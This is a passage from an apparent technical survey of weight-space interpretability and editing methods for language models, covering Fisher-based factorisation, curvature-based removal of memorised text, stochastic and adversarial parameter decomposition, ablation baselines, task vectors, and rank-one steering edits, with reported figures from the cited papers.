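Before the move, they remove from hⱼ its overlap with the directions of other factors, except those that nearly duplicate it. The directions hⱼ and −hⱼ give the same matrix hⱼhⱼᵀ, so the factorisation does not determine the sign. They try both signs and report the higher ratio.

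The 2023 experiments used fine-tuned classifiers and moves of length 0.1. The figures below come from a later revision of the paper, which tests SmolLM2-360M, a language model with 360 million parameters, using moves of length 20. Each figure is an average over 128 randomly chosen factors and compares the top 16 inputs for each factor with 1,000 random inputs. For CLINC150, the revision uses 32 factors and 200 random inputs.

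| Task | NPEFF | Same method, predicted answer's gradient only | Clusters of gradients | Principal directions of gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 16.5 | 16.9 | 3.79 | 5.55 |
| YAT (topic of a question) | 22.0 | 25.5 | 14.2 | 4.48 |
| CLINC150 (purpose of a request) | 12.5 | 15.5 | 10.4 | 2.34 |
| TriviaQA (trivia answers) | 45.1 | 51.1 | 33.0 | 3.95 |

On trivia questions, a move along an NPEFF direction typically changed the output about 45 times as much on the factor's top inputs as on random ones. This isn't because the top inputs are more sensitive to weight changes in general. Matena and Raffel compared the overall size of the Fisher matrices and found that those of the top inputs were slightly smaller, at 0.82 to 0.95 times the size for random inputs. In GPT-2 Medium, the corresponding ratios of output change were 37.0 for film reviews and 34.4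 for question topics.

The individual figures are less reliable than the overall pattern. When Matena and Raffel repeated the factorisation from five random starting points, the ratio for CLINC150 ranged from 9.4 to 21.6. Reporting the better of two signs also raises every ratio. Random directions of the same length would show by how much, but the comparison doesn't include them. The 2023 tests used held-out inputs, while the revision appears to take its top inputs from the data that produced the factors.

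The ratio also doesn't measure the absolute size of the change. It is 45 when the mean divergence is 0.045 nats on the top inputs and 0.001 on random ones, and also when those values are 4.5 and 0.1. It doesn't show which way the output moved either. Matena and Raffel say that their code can disrupt a behaviour but is insufficient for more sophisticated changes to it.

A higher ratio doesn't always mean a better set of directions. The faster version of the method, which uses only the gradient of the predicted answer, had the higher ratio on all four tasks. But on CLINC150, which has 151 possible answers, the top inputs all shared one prediction for 87.1% of its factors, compared with 22.9% for full NPEFF. The faster version mostly recovered whatever dominated the model's choice and missed many of the weaker influences that full NPEFF found. Moving along a dominant direction is bound to be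 disruptive. The full method takes longer, at about 8 seconds per CLINC150 input against 1.6 for the gradient alone.

A factor with an obvious theme can apply to fewer inputs than the theme suggests. The top inputs for one film-review factor praise a director or actor, usually by name. When Matena and Raffel had another language model rewrite those reviews to be negative, the average coefficient fell from 0.192 to 0.014. Removing the names lowered it to 0.094. Both results fit the theme, but Matena and Raffel could also write new reviews that praised directors and actors by name and had a coefficient of zero. An investigator who moved the weights along this direction and tested only the top inputs would overestimate how many reviews the change affects.

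### Removing directions with low average curvature

NPEFF keeps each input's Fisher information separate, which takes a lot of computing resources for large models. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) instead averaged the Fisher information over a dataset and used the result to edit a seven-billion-parameter language model. They aimed to stop the model from reciting passages of its training data while leaving its general abilities intact.

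The edit depends on curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. Earlier research had found that memorised examples have high curvature, since a small change to the weights can stop the model from reproducing them. But each memorised example depends on its own directions in weight space. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 100 on a memorised passage and zero on 999 other inputs, so its average curvature is 0.1. A general-purpose direction with a curvature of 2 on every input has an average of 2. The general-purpose direction therefore ranks far above the memorisation direction on average, although it ranks below it on the memorised passage alone.

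Merullo and colleagues estimated average curvature with a standard approximation called K-FAC (Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature). For each weight matrix it needs only two sets of statistics, one on the activations entering the matrix and one on the gradients coming back to it. The activation statistics yield a set of directions vⱼ to read from, and the gradient statistics a set of directions uᵢ to write to. The matrix is then exactly a sum of rank-one subcomponents,

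W = Σ cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ, where cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ,

and the estimated curvature of each is the product of two numbers, one for uᵢ and one for vⱼ. The edit keeps the subcomponents with the highest curvature until they account for a chosen share of the total, then deletes the rest. In the seven-billion-parameter model, OLMo-2 7B, that share was 60%, in two of the three feedforward matrices of layers 23 to 25.

The statistics came from about 20 million tokens of ordinary text and required no list of memorised passages, though Merullo and colleagues did use such a list to choose which layers to edit. They compared the edit with BalancedSubnet, which uses the list to train a mask over individual weights that makes the model worse at the listed passages while keeping it good at other text.

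Before the curvature edit, OLMo-2 7B completed 99.9% of the test passages word for word. Afterwards it completed 3.4% of held-out passages from its training data and 16.1% of a set of famous historical quotations. With BalancedSubnet, it completed a similar share of the held-out passages (6.0%) but 60.0% of the quotations, which differ from the passages BalancedSubnet had trained on. Perplexity on other text rose from 19.04 to 22.84 with the curvature edit and to 23.59 with BalancedSubnet. On a one-billion-parameter version, the curvature edit again removed more quotations, but BalancedSubnet had the lower perplexity, 25.41 against 26.53.

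It is less certain that curvature caused the success. Merullo and colleagues also tried a simpler edit based on singular values, which ranks the rank-one pieces of a matrix by size and needs no data. On the larger model, it left 17.5% of the quotations, almost the same as the curvature edit, at a slightly lower perplexity of 22.49. The curvature edit had a clearer advantage on the smaller model, where it left 27.7% of the quotations, compared with 39.6% for the simpler edit. The researchers tuned the two edits separately and applied them to different layers, so even that gap may not be due to curvature alone.

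Merullo and colleagues ran a cleaner test on an image classifier, where they could control what it memorised by giving 10% of its training images random labels. A network can learn such labels only by memorising them. Before the edit, the classifier gave the memorised label for 81.6% of these images and the true label for 10.5%. After the edit, the figures were 3.5% and 66.5%, and accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. The singular-value edit removed as many memorised labels but recovered fewer true ones (58.9%). So the network could already recognise these images, but the deleted directions had been overriding that ability.

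In the language model, the edit also unintentionally damaged other abilities. The edited model's accuracy was 95% to 106% of the original's on logical reasoning and 93% to 99% on questions where the prompt included the relevant text, but only 74% to 86% when it had to recall facts and 66% to 74% on arithmetic. On one word problem, it reproduced the original model's reasoning exactly, then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Accuracy barely changed on common kinds of facts, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% on the chief executives of companies.

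Low average curvature therefore means that few inputs use a direction, though those inputs may still need it. Merullo and colleagues could partly predict the damage from activations alone. In the edited layers, inputs for arithmetic interacted strongly with low-curvature directions, as memorised text does, while inputs for the more robust tasks interacted with them much less. They can't tell whether the model memorised its arithmetic or calculates it with precise mechanisms that few other inputs need, because the edit would damage either.

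The edit may also suppress memorised text without erasing it. When Merullo and colleagues changed the position of the prompts, the average length of text that the edited model recited verbatim rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. They do not claim to have removed the memories completely, and expect that further training could bring some back.

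## Splitting the weights into components and removing them

Merullo and colleagues deleted the same subcomponents for every input, and the model got worse at arithmetic because arithmetic needs directions that most text does not. In ablation-based parameter decomposition, researchers choose what to remove separately for each input. They split the weights into components, predict which ones the network needs, remove the rest and compare the output with the original. Because they remove whole components, they can also detect effects that appear only after a large change to the weights, which a gradient at the original weights misses.

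### From gradient estimates to trial removals

Braun and colleagues proposed the idea in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* and called their method Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD). Suppose a network has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The weights responsible may be scattered over several layers, but together they form a single vector in parameter space. Removing that vector should change the output on inputs that use the fact and leave it unchanged on all others. APD looks for a set of vectors that meets three requirements:

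- The components add up to the network's weights.
- As few of them as possible reproduce the network's output on any one input.
- Each is as simple as possible, with low rank and few layers involved.

Requiring the components to add up to the weights is stricter than requiring them to reproduce the network's behaviour, because different weights could produce the same behaviour.

Testing every combination of removals would require a separate run of the network for each, so Braun and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much each component influences the output on a given input. They kept only the components with the largest estimates, ran the network using their sum as the weights, and adjusted these components to bring the output closer to the original network's. In some cases they also matched some of the hidden activations to the original network's, since the components could otherwise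 learn to reach the same output by a different computation.

APD recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks, with small errors. One of these networks computed more functions than it had neurons, and another spread each function over several layers. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) explained in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* why the method was hard to extend. Every APD component is as large as the whole network, so a hundred components need a hundred times the memory. The investigator has to fix the number of active components in advance, and APD found the right mechanisms only within a narrow range of settings. Gradients are also often a poor guide to the effect of removing a component.

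The same researchers replaced APD with Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD), which uses rank-one subcomponents to save memory and drops the gradient estimates and the fixed number of components. Small auxiliary networks learn to predict how far each subcomponent can be removed on a given input, and training tests the predictions by carrying out removals. Goodfire's *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition* compares this to pulling blocks from a Jenga tower without toppling it. In one run on a toy network with five features, five of SPD's 20 initial subcomponents came to match the features, and the other 15 shrank to almost nothing. SPD also decomposed a three-layer network that APD could not reliably decompose, though its results still depended noticeably on the settings.

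### Causal importance and masks

The prediction is called causal importance, written g. A value of 1 means that removing the subcomponent, even partly, would change the output on this input. A value of 0 means that it can be removed by any amount. During training, each subcomponent gets a mask

m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r is a number between 0 and 1. If g is 1, the mask is 1 whatever r is, and the subcomponent stays. If g is 0, the mask equals r and can take any value from complete removal to none. With g = 0.3 and r = 0.5, the mask is 0.65. Multiplying every subcomponent by its mask and adding up the results gives altered weights W′, and the loss is the divergence between the two outputs, averaged over inputs. For a language model this is KL(f(x, W)‖f(x, W′)).

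Setting g to 1 everywhere would satisfy this loss on its own, because nothing would ever be removed. SPD therefore adds a penalty on causal importance. Together, the two terms push g towards zero wherever varying the mask between 0 and 1 makes little difference to the output. The procedure is called stochastic ablation because SPD draws each r at random. Each draw gives one combination of full and partial removals to test.

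SPD based each prediction only on how strongly the subcomponent itself responded to the input, which is too little information for text. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, give the example "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager". Both occurrences of "bank" could get the same score, although the second is probably more important for what follows. They added a small attention layer so the prediction could take the other words into account.

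They then applied SPD with 96 subcomponents to GPT-2 small, using two sentences: "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". Suppressing the directions specific to one athlete made the model much less likely to name his sport, with little effect on the other sentence. However, because the dataset is so small, most of the model's weights are unnecessary for both sentences, and training can use them to build a smaller circuit that the original model never had. Christensen and Smith countered this by replacing only some layers at a time, and they also checked their edits on 100 synthetic facts.

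### Adding an adversary

In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed all of a language model except the matrices that convert words into activations and back. Their method, adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), keeps APD's three requirements and adds that unneeded components must be removable in any combination, fully or partly, without changing the output. SPD had only approximated this added requirement.

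Random masks are a weak test of this requirement because they sample typical combinations of removals and may miss the worst ones, which can be very rare. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained a decomposition with random masks only, they found masks that made the model worse than random guessing. VPD therefore also trains against an adversary, an optimiser that adjusts the values of r step by step to maximise the KL divergence. The adversary can remove only what the causal importances mark as removable, so it succeeds only if some of those predictions are wrong.

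For each matrix, VPD includes a remainder containing whatever the subcomponents leave out, so the subcomponents and the remainder add up exactly to the weights. The remainder always has a causal importance of zero. If it contained anything the model needed, the adversary could raise the loss by removing it.

Encouraging simplicity required a new penalty because a single rank-one matrix can serve two unrelated purposes. The penalty for a subcomponent that is fully important at s positions in the text is proportional to s · log₂(1 + s). This grows slightly faster than s, so splitting a subcomponent that serves two purposes lowers the total penalty. For example, one subcomponent needed at 500 positions has a penalty of about 4,480, while two needed at 250 positions each have a combined penalty of about 3,990.

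### The test on a language model

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed 24 matrices, which contain about 28 million of the model's 67 million parameters. They started with 38,912 subcomponents. After training, roughly 10,000 were still in use, meaning that their average causal importance exceeded one in a million. The average per position was 205 subcomponents, spread unevenly across layers, with 19 in layer 1 and 92 in layer 3.

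The table shows the model's prediction error under different masks, with the remainders left out.

| What stays in the model | Cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 |
| Subcomponents under random masks | 2.84 |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 |

Random masks do less damage than removing every unimportant subcomponent, probably because they leave each unimportant subcomponent half in place on average. Raising the cut-off from 0 to 0.5 makes only a modest difference, which fits Bushnaq and colleagues' remark that causal importance is largely all-or-nothing in practice. Removal still does substantial damage, since the original model had reached a loss of 2.94 after only 11.8% of its training compute.

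A subcomponent with an importance of zero can still affect the output. At the end of training, the penalties on causal importance contributed about 0.22 to the total loss, or about 0.001 for each of the 205 subcomponents per position. The KL terms in the loss are measured in nats, so a subcomponent was worth keeping only if it reduced the average divergence by more than roughly 0.001 nats. A higher penalty would have made more subcomponents "unimportant" without any change to the model.

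The subcomponents also vary from run to run. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition from different random starting points and matched each subcomponent with its closest counterpart in another run. The average cosine similarity was 0.28, where 1 means the same direction. It was 0.01 before training, so the runs have something in common, but another run may not yield the same subcomponent to remove. The researchers suspect that many decompositions may be equally valid.

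### Why removing everything "unimportant" at once can mislead

Given the text "< u , v", the model predicts a closing ">" with probability 0.547. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for a circuit, a small set of subcomponents that would still make this prediction. The circuit had 158 subcomponents when they required it to withstand adversarial masks, but 14 were enough when they only removed everything outside it.

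The larger circuit includes subcomponents in the attention output of layer 1, which help carry information about the open bracket to the position of "v". Removing the layer 1 attention outputs at that position from the original model cuts the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.015 and makes the end of the document the most likely continuation. But when Bushnaq and colleagues removed them from the circuit, with everything outside it already removed, the probability of ">" stayed at about 1.000. Someone who ran only this second experiment would have concluded that layer 1 attention was irrelevant. With adversarial masks on the subcomponents outside the circuit, the same removal lowered the probability to 0.021, close to the original model's result.

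For example, suppose component A adds 3 to the right word's logit, B adds another 2, and C adds 4 to the logit of a rival word. In the intact model, the right word leads by 1 and has a probability of 73%. If only A remains, it leads by 3 and has a probability of 95%, so B and C seem unnecessary. But removing B alone leaves the right word behind by 1, with a probability of 27%. B is unnecessary only when C is also removed. Heimersheim and Nanda described this problem with circuits that leave out the harmful components.

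Bushnaq and colleagues found the same pattern for "The princess lost", after which the model predicts "her" with probability 0.586. The table shows the probability of "her" for two circuits under three kinds of mask.

| How they found the circuit | Subcomponents | Everything else removed | Random masks | Adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing everything else | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | Below 0.0005 |
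| Random and adversarial masks | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six subcomponents do form a real pathway. Four of them pass on the information that the princess is female, and the other two respond to the verb "lost". Together, the six also predict "her" after "The lady lost". But they don't suppress the pathways that favour other words, and an adversary can restore those pathways. Random masks did not expose this problem. A third circuit of 14 subcomponents, which the researchers found using random masks alone, also fell below 0.0005 under adversarial masks.

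The difference in size between the circuits is harder to interpret. The penalty on causal importance was about eleven times as high in the search that produced six subcomponents as in the search that produced 150, so the adversary is not the only reason the second circuit is larger. (In the bracket case, it was twice as high for the smaller circuit.) Both searches also rewarded a high probability for the chosen word instead of a match with the original output, so both circuits overshoot 0.586. KL divergence from the original output would have penalised the overshoot and might have kept more of the competing pathways even without an adversary.

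### A decomposition that is only a lookup table

A decomposition can match the original output on every input even if its components have nothing to do with how the network works. Bushnaq and colleagues demonstrate this with a deliberately useless decomposition. It has a low-rank component θₓ for each training input x, which produces the original model's output on x when used alone. This component has a causal importance of 1 on x and 0 on every other input. A final component, whose causal importance is always 0, makes the components sum to the model's weights.

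The components in this decomposition have the correct sum, only one is needed per input, and together they reproduce every training output. But these invented components amount to a table of inputs and answers. Anyone could construct them without looking inside the model, and they would be useless on a new input.

The lookup table fails if unneeded components must be removable in any combination. On input x, the components for all other inputs have an importance of zero, so keeping a few of them should not change the output, but they would interfere with θₓ and change it. The requirement also allows researchers to combine explanations. If one set of components explains the output on one input and another set explains it on a second input, the two sets together should still give the right output on both.

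A less artificial comparison supports the same conclusion. Transcoders are simpler trained substitutes for a network's feedforward layers. Bushnaq and colleagues trained some to reproduce the model's final output, then tested each on either the original model's activations or activations that already contained errors from earlier substitutes. The best transcoders raised the loss by 0.18 when the test matched their training. Those trained on the original activations raised it by 2.9 to 3.5 when the activations contained errors. They had learned to give the right output under one set of conditions, but not to approximate each layer in general. VPD raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 in every test, so it was far more consistent than the transcoders, though worse than the best of them when the test matched their training.

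### How much robustness is enough

VPD doesn't fully meet its own requirement. Bushnaq and colleagues gave the adversary increasing numbers of optimisation steps on a batch of 128 texts and measured the KL divergence from the original model.

| Adversary's optimisation steps | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, random masks gave about 0.24 nats in an evaluation that masked a random selection of the matrices. A model that gave all 50,277 vocabulary entries the same probability would differ from the original by at most ln 50,277, or 10.8 nats. At 160 steps, the masked model therefore matches the original less closely than this uniform model would, although the adversary has removed only subcomponents that were supposed to be unimportant.

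Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness than this, but they argue that complete robustness is too strict a requirement. A network can hold more circuits than it has neurons, and the idle ones each add a little noise. Suppose 1,000 idle circuits each randomly shift a value up or down by 0.01. The shifts mostly cancel, leaving a total of around 0.3. An adversary that removed every circuit with a negative shift would leave a total of about 5, but most people would still say that the network wasn't using these circuits. To make such attacks harder, the evaluation allows the adversary only one set of r values for the whole batch, so it has to find weaknesses that many texts share.

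They admit they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough, but they propose a practical standard. The decomposition is robust enough if the removals an investigator might realistically make, on the data they would realistically use, are unlikely to hit a combination that breaks it. Someone who wants to erase a model's knowledge of biology, for example, would remove subcomponents that are important only in biological texts. They would then need the model to behave normally on other subjects, though a few isolated failures may be acceptable.

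This is a sensible standard for editing, but neither of the published robustness measures shows whether VPD meets it. A person removing biology subcomponents chooses them for a reason, so the average over random masks could be too optimistic. But they aren't trying to cause damage, so 40 nats could be far too pessimistic. An investigator could test this directly by removing the biology subcomponents and measuring the KL divergence on texts where their causal importance is zero. To test whether explanations combine, the investigator could run the model on one input while keeping the subcomponents important for that input along with those important for several others. Bushnaq and colleagues say it is unclear whether their decomposition is robust enough for combining explanations, and suggest directing future adversaries towards such combinations.

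The number of steps is also a poor general standard, because it depends on the size of each step and on the optimiser, which Bushnaq and colleagues call relatively primitive. A better adversary might do in 20 steps what theirs did in 160. Robustness to 20 steps is therefore useful for comparing decompositions under the same adversary, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular removal is safe.

Whether a decomposition passes the practical test depends on what it is used for. The biology editor needs it to work for one planned removal. A researcher studying how the model closes brackets has to test many more combinations, because they don't know in advance which removals will be informative. The bracket result shows that this testing matters even without an adversary, since removing a layer's attention outputs is an ordinary experiment.

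### What to put in place of the removed part

All of these methods remove a piece of the weights by scaling it towards zero. Researchers who ablate activations have several alternatives to zero, and they use the main options to answer different questions. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value for a component's activation, since there is no reason to expect it to be neutral for the rest of the model.

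| Replacement | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | What happens without this part's contribution? | Can push later layers outside their normal range |
| Mean over a dataset | What happens if this part no longer varies with the input? | The mean may be a value that never occurs, and it depends on the dataset |
| Resampled value from another input | What happens if this part carries information from a different input? | Depends on which input supplies the value |
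| Constant that minimises the loss | How well can the model do if this part is fixed at its best value? | Has to be fitted, and may hide some of the damage |

The choice of replacement matters more in some cases than in others, and it hardly matters when the result is clear enough. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a model that had learned from examples in its prompt to add one to every sum. Ablating the attention heads responsible made the model return to ordinary addition on 100% of the problems, whether the replacement was zero, a mean or a value specific to the problem.

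The choice of replacement value had a larger effect in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), which looked for backup heads in GPT-2 small, the heads that take over when those that normally do a task are missing. The paper scored each ranking of heads by how well it separated backups from other heads, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect separation. Rankings based on ablating one head at a time scored 0.603 when the replacement was zero, 0.691 with resampled values and 0.753 with the mean. Accounting for joint ablations made more difference than the replacement value. The paper's own ranking, which does this, scored between 0.941 and 0.974 whatever the replacement.

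*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) found that zero ablation can also make the wrong heads look important. In a three-billion-parameter Llama model, one group of heads preserved accuracy best on several languages when the researchers zeroed all the others. Yet zeroing that group did much less damage than zeroing the heads of the proposed circuit. The paper suggests that the group's high score could reflect redundancy, or the removal of other heads that were interfering. The second explanation resembles the bracket case, where a circuit did well because its competitors had been removed. Testing what happens when the circuit is ablated, as well as when everything outside it is, helps to catch such errors.

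Mean ablation has also been criticized. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports earlier objections that it can take a model outside its normal range, affect performance unpredictably and remove variation that the model depends on. In the paper's early tests, values sampled from the full range of training text disrupted circuits much more than the mean did. The paper still uses the mean, arguing that the loss in faithfulness is not too serious.

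The replacement can also change a score by changing its scale. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines a circuit's faithfulness as

(circuit − empty) / (full model − empty),

where each term is average performance and "empty" means that every part has been replaced by its mean. Suppose the full model scores 4, the circuit 3 and the empty model 0. Faithfulness is then 0.75. If another replacement lowered the empty model's score to −4 and left the circuit's at 3, faithfulness would rise to 0.875, although the circuit performed no better. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) therefore measures the same heads under removal and two kinds of patching, and does not assume that there is one correct circuit independent of the method.

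Bushnaq and colleagues say that working with parameters avoids the need to choose a baseline for activations. It does remove the need to pick a dataset for the mean or another input to sample from, but setting weights to zero can still be misleading. Christensen and Smith note that an attention head with all its query and key weights removed still attends, giving every available position equal weight, so its output becomes an average over the text.

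In another example, from the bracket experiment, Bushnaq and colleagues removed all but one of the circuit's attention output subcomponents in layer 3, and the probability of ">" fell only from 0.547 to 0.498. Removing the last one as well essentially destroyed the prediction. They think this subcomponent mainly sets the usual size of the activations and does no sophisticated computation.

Mean ablation would help distinguish these possibilities, and it is easy to do on weights. A rank-one subcomponent b aᵀ contributes b(a·h) to its layer's output. Suppose a·h is always between 4.9 and 5.1, with a mean of 5. Deleting the subcomponent shifts the layer's output by about 5b on every input, which could ruin the model. Mean ablation also adds 5b to the layer's bias, so the output changes by at most 0.1b. If the model fails after deletion alone but not after mean ablation, it relied on the subcomponent's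 constant contribution, not on how that contribution varies with the input.

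## Using fine-tuning differences and rank-one edits as directions

Decomposition methods find directions first, and the investigator then has to work out what each one does. An investigator who already has a behaviour in mind can instead train a model to show it, or collect replies that show it, and compute a direction from the result.

### Task vectors

The simplest direction of this kind is the difference between two sets of weights. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, called it a task vector:

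τ = W(fine-tuned) − W(base).

The edited model has weights W + λτ. Setting λ = 1 gives the fine-tuned model, and a negative λ moves the weights in the opposite direction. Training never passed through the weights at negative λ, so only a test can show whether a model with those weights behaves like the opposite of the fine-tuned one.

Ilharco and colleagues ran that test on CLIP, a family of models that classify images, and on GPT-2 Large. They fine-tuned CLIP on eight tasks, such as reading traffic signs, and subtracted each task vector in turn. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on toxic online comments and subtracted that task vector to make the model's output less toxic. The table gives the figures for the largest CLIP model and for 1,000 texts generated by GPT-2.

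| Weights | CLIP: accuracy on the eight tasks | CLIP: accuracy on ImageNet (control) | GPT-2: toxic texts | GPT-2: perplexity on other text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 64.8% | 75.5% | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned | 94.0% | 72.6% | 57% | 16.6 |
| Task vector subtracted | 19.0% | 72.9% | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Random vector of the same size | 60.9% | 72.9% | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Trained to do worse on the task | 3.9% | 16.3% | 0.0% | Over 10¹⁰ |

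The random vector is the most useful comparison. It lowered ImageNet accuracy exactly as much as the task vector did, but it reduced accuracy on the eight target tasks by only 3.9 points, compared with 45.8 for the task vector. Any change of that size may therefore do the same damage to ImageNet accuracy, while the loss on the target tasks depends on the direction.

The small loss on the control task also depends on how the investigator picks λ. Ilharco and colleagues chose it on held-out data. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025) repeated the subtraction and reported the lowest target accuracy that kept at least 95% of the control accuracy. The three CLIP models fell to between 20% and 24% on the target tasks. This rule limits the loss on the control task by design, so the test's result is the drop in target accuracy. *Model Merging in the Era of Large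 Language Models* (2026) warns that subtracting with a larger λ can also harm general abilities.

Task vectors are usually nearly perpendicular to each other, except when the tasks are similar, such as recognising digits. This may be why adding them works fairly well. A CLIP model with two task vectors added kept, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of two separate fine-tuned models. With all eight added, it kept 91.2%. Researchers have since used the same subtraction to compute "personality vectors", which the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) mentions.

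### What else a fine-tuning difference contains

A task vector reflects everything that fine-tuning changed, which may include the topics and style of the training text. The same is true of a fine-tuned model's output when it is used as a reference.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed how strong this extra content can be. They examined 33 models fine-tuned on narrow data, such as risky financial advice or false facts about baking cakes. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text unrelated to the fine-tuning, and averaged the difference between their middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens. When they translated these average differences into words, 20% to 80% of the top 20 words related to the training topic, depending on the kind of model.

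Adding a larger multiple of the difference to the activations made the topic obvious. For example, the model trained on financial advice promoted high-growth stocks when asked for a clean joke. With these clues and at most five prompts, an investigator language model could identify at least the broad aim of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. Without the clues, it could do so for 39%, even with 50 prompts.

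Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by always making text about cakes more likely. To test this, they reset the activations along the difference to their original values in three fine-tuned models. All three then did worse on the fine-tuning data. Two did better on ordinary text, as expected if they had overfit, and the third did slightly worse, though no more so than when the researchers reset other directions.

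These measurements concern activations, so extending them to weights is an inference, but a fairly safe one. The two models received the same text and differ only in their weights, so the weight difference must have caused the shift. A task vector from narrow training will therefore push the output towards the training topic on every input, and a larger λ will probably push it harder. An investigator who adds such a vector and sees a change on unrelated prompts may be seeing an effect of the topic rather than the behaviour. To check, the investigator could build a second vector from text on the same topic that lacks the behaviour and see whether it has the same effect.

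Adding one sample of ordinary text for every ten fine-tuning samples also weakened the traces considerably, and with equal amounts the investigating model could no longer reliably identify the topic. However, the added text made one of the models, Llama 3.2 1B, learn the false facts less well. Broad fine-tuning, the kind that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant, left few traces or none.

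### Subtracting two opposed fine-tunes

Contrastive weight steering reduces the unwanted content by training two models on the same prompts, one to show the behaviour and the other to show its opposite. The direction is the difference between their weights. Suppose the first entry of a two-entry weight vector controls the behaviour and the second controls the topic. If the two training runs change the weights by (2, 3) and (−1, 3), the difference is (3, 0), so the topic changes cancel. In a real network, the two runs won't change the shared part identically, so some of it will remain in the difference.

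In *C-ΔΘ*, Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) credit the method to Fierro and Roger and test a version that edits only the output matrices of the feedforward layers. To make chat models refuse harmful requests more often, they trained one copy to open its replies with a refusal and another to open them with agreement. They then added a multiple of the difference between the two copies' weights to the original weights. They tested six Llama and Gemma models on five categories of request, with one training run for each combination of model and category.

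Averaged over the five categories, the edit raised Llama-3.1-8B's refusals of harmful requests from 25.8% to 65.0%. It also raised refusals of harmless requests from 1.2% to 8.3%, a side effect that varied a lot by category. The model edited for requests about crime refused 15.4% of harmless requests, while the one edited for hate refused 0.8%.

Kasliwal and colleagues' own method restricts the same edit to the 15% or 20% of feedforward output channels that seem most relevant to refusing. For the crime and hate categories, it changed accuracy on general knowledge and mathematics by less than two percentage points in the two models they examined most closely. In the worst case, though, the share of instructions that Llama followed correctly fell from 73.9% to 65.4%.

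A direction can also have a broader effect than its training data suggests. After an edit trained only on requests about crime, Llama's refusal rate on a separate test with 44 categories of harmful request rose from 75.0% to 95.2%. "Refuse harmful requests" would describe this direction better than "refuse requests about crime", because the contrast removed what the two training runs had in common and left the difference between them, which was refusing in general.

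### From an activation direction to a rank-one edit

Finding a direction in activation space is often faster than training two models. The investigator collects replies that show the behaviour and replies that don't, averages a layer's activations over each group, and subtracts one average from the other. The result, v, is called a steering vector. Adding v to the layer's bias shifts the layer's output by the same amount on every input.

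Changing the layer's weight matrix can make the shift depend on the input. The smallest such change is a rank-one edit, ΔW = λ b aᵀ, where a is the read direction, b the write direction and λ the strength. *Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) derives all three from a steering vector without further training, separately for each attention head and feedforward neuron.

The edit must change the output only along v, so its write direction is v̂, which is v scaled to length one. For the read direction, Sun and colleagues assume that a trained component already responds to the relevant inputs. The component's output along v̂ is v̂ᵀWh, which equals (Wᵀv̂)·h, so they use Wᵀv̂, also scaled to length one, as the read direction. The edit is then strongest on inputs where the component already writes strongly along v̂.

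Take v̂ = (1, 0) and a component whose matrix W has the rows (3, 4) and (0, 2). Then Wᵀv̂ = (3, 4), which has length 5, and the read direction is (0.6, 0.8). With λ = 0.5, the edit adds (0.3, 0.4) to the first row, making it (3.3, 4.4), and leaves the second row alone. The component's output along v̂ has grown by 10% on every input. This holds generally, because substituting the two directions into the formula gives

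ΔW = (λ / ‖Wᵀv̂‖) v̂v̂ᵀW.

The edit multiplies what the component already writes along v̂ by a constant. At λ = −5 in the example, it would remove that output completely, which is an ablation. The edit can't make the component write along v̂ on inputs where it previously wrote nothing in that direction.

The edit's strength, λ, depends on g, the cosine similarity between v and the component's output on its average input. λ is positive if the component usually writes towards v, negative if it usually writes against v, and zero if the size of g is below a cut-off. For example, with a cut-off of 0.2 and a scale of 0.8, a component with g = 0.5 gets λ = (0.5 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.375, one with g = −0.5 gets −0.375, and one with g = 0.1 gets zero.

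Sun and colleagues measured truthfulness on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B by whether the model gave a true answer a higher probability than a plausible false one. They compared the edit with three ways of steering activations, at settings where the models did equally well on mathematics, programming and common-sense questions. Truthfulness was 9.8% higher with the edit than with the best of the three. In a similar comparison on two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B-Thinking and OpenMath-Nemotron-7B, the edit shortened the written reasoning by 12.2% more at equal accuracy. Two of the three steering methods, both of which act on a single layer, barely shortened it. The truthfulness test measures only which of two given answers is more probable under the model, so it is weak evidence of what the edited models would write when composing their own answers.

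### Folding an input-dependent direction into the weights

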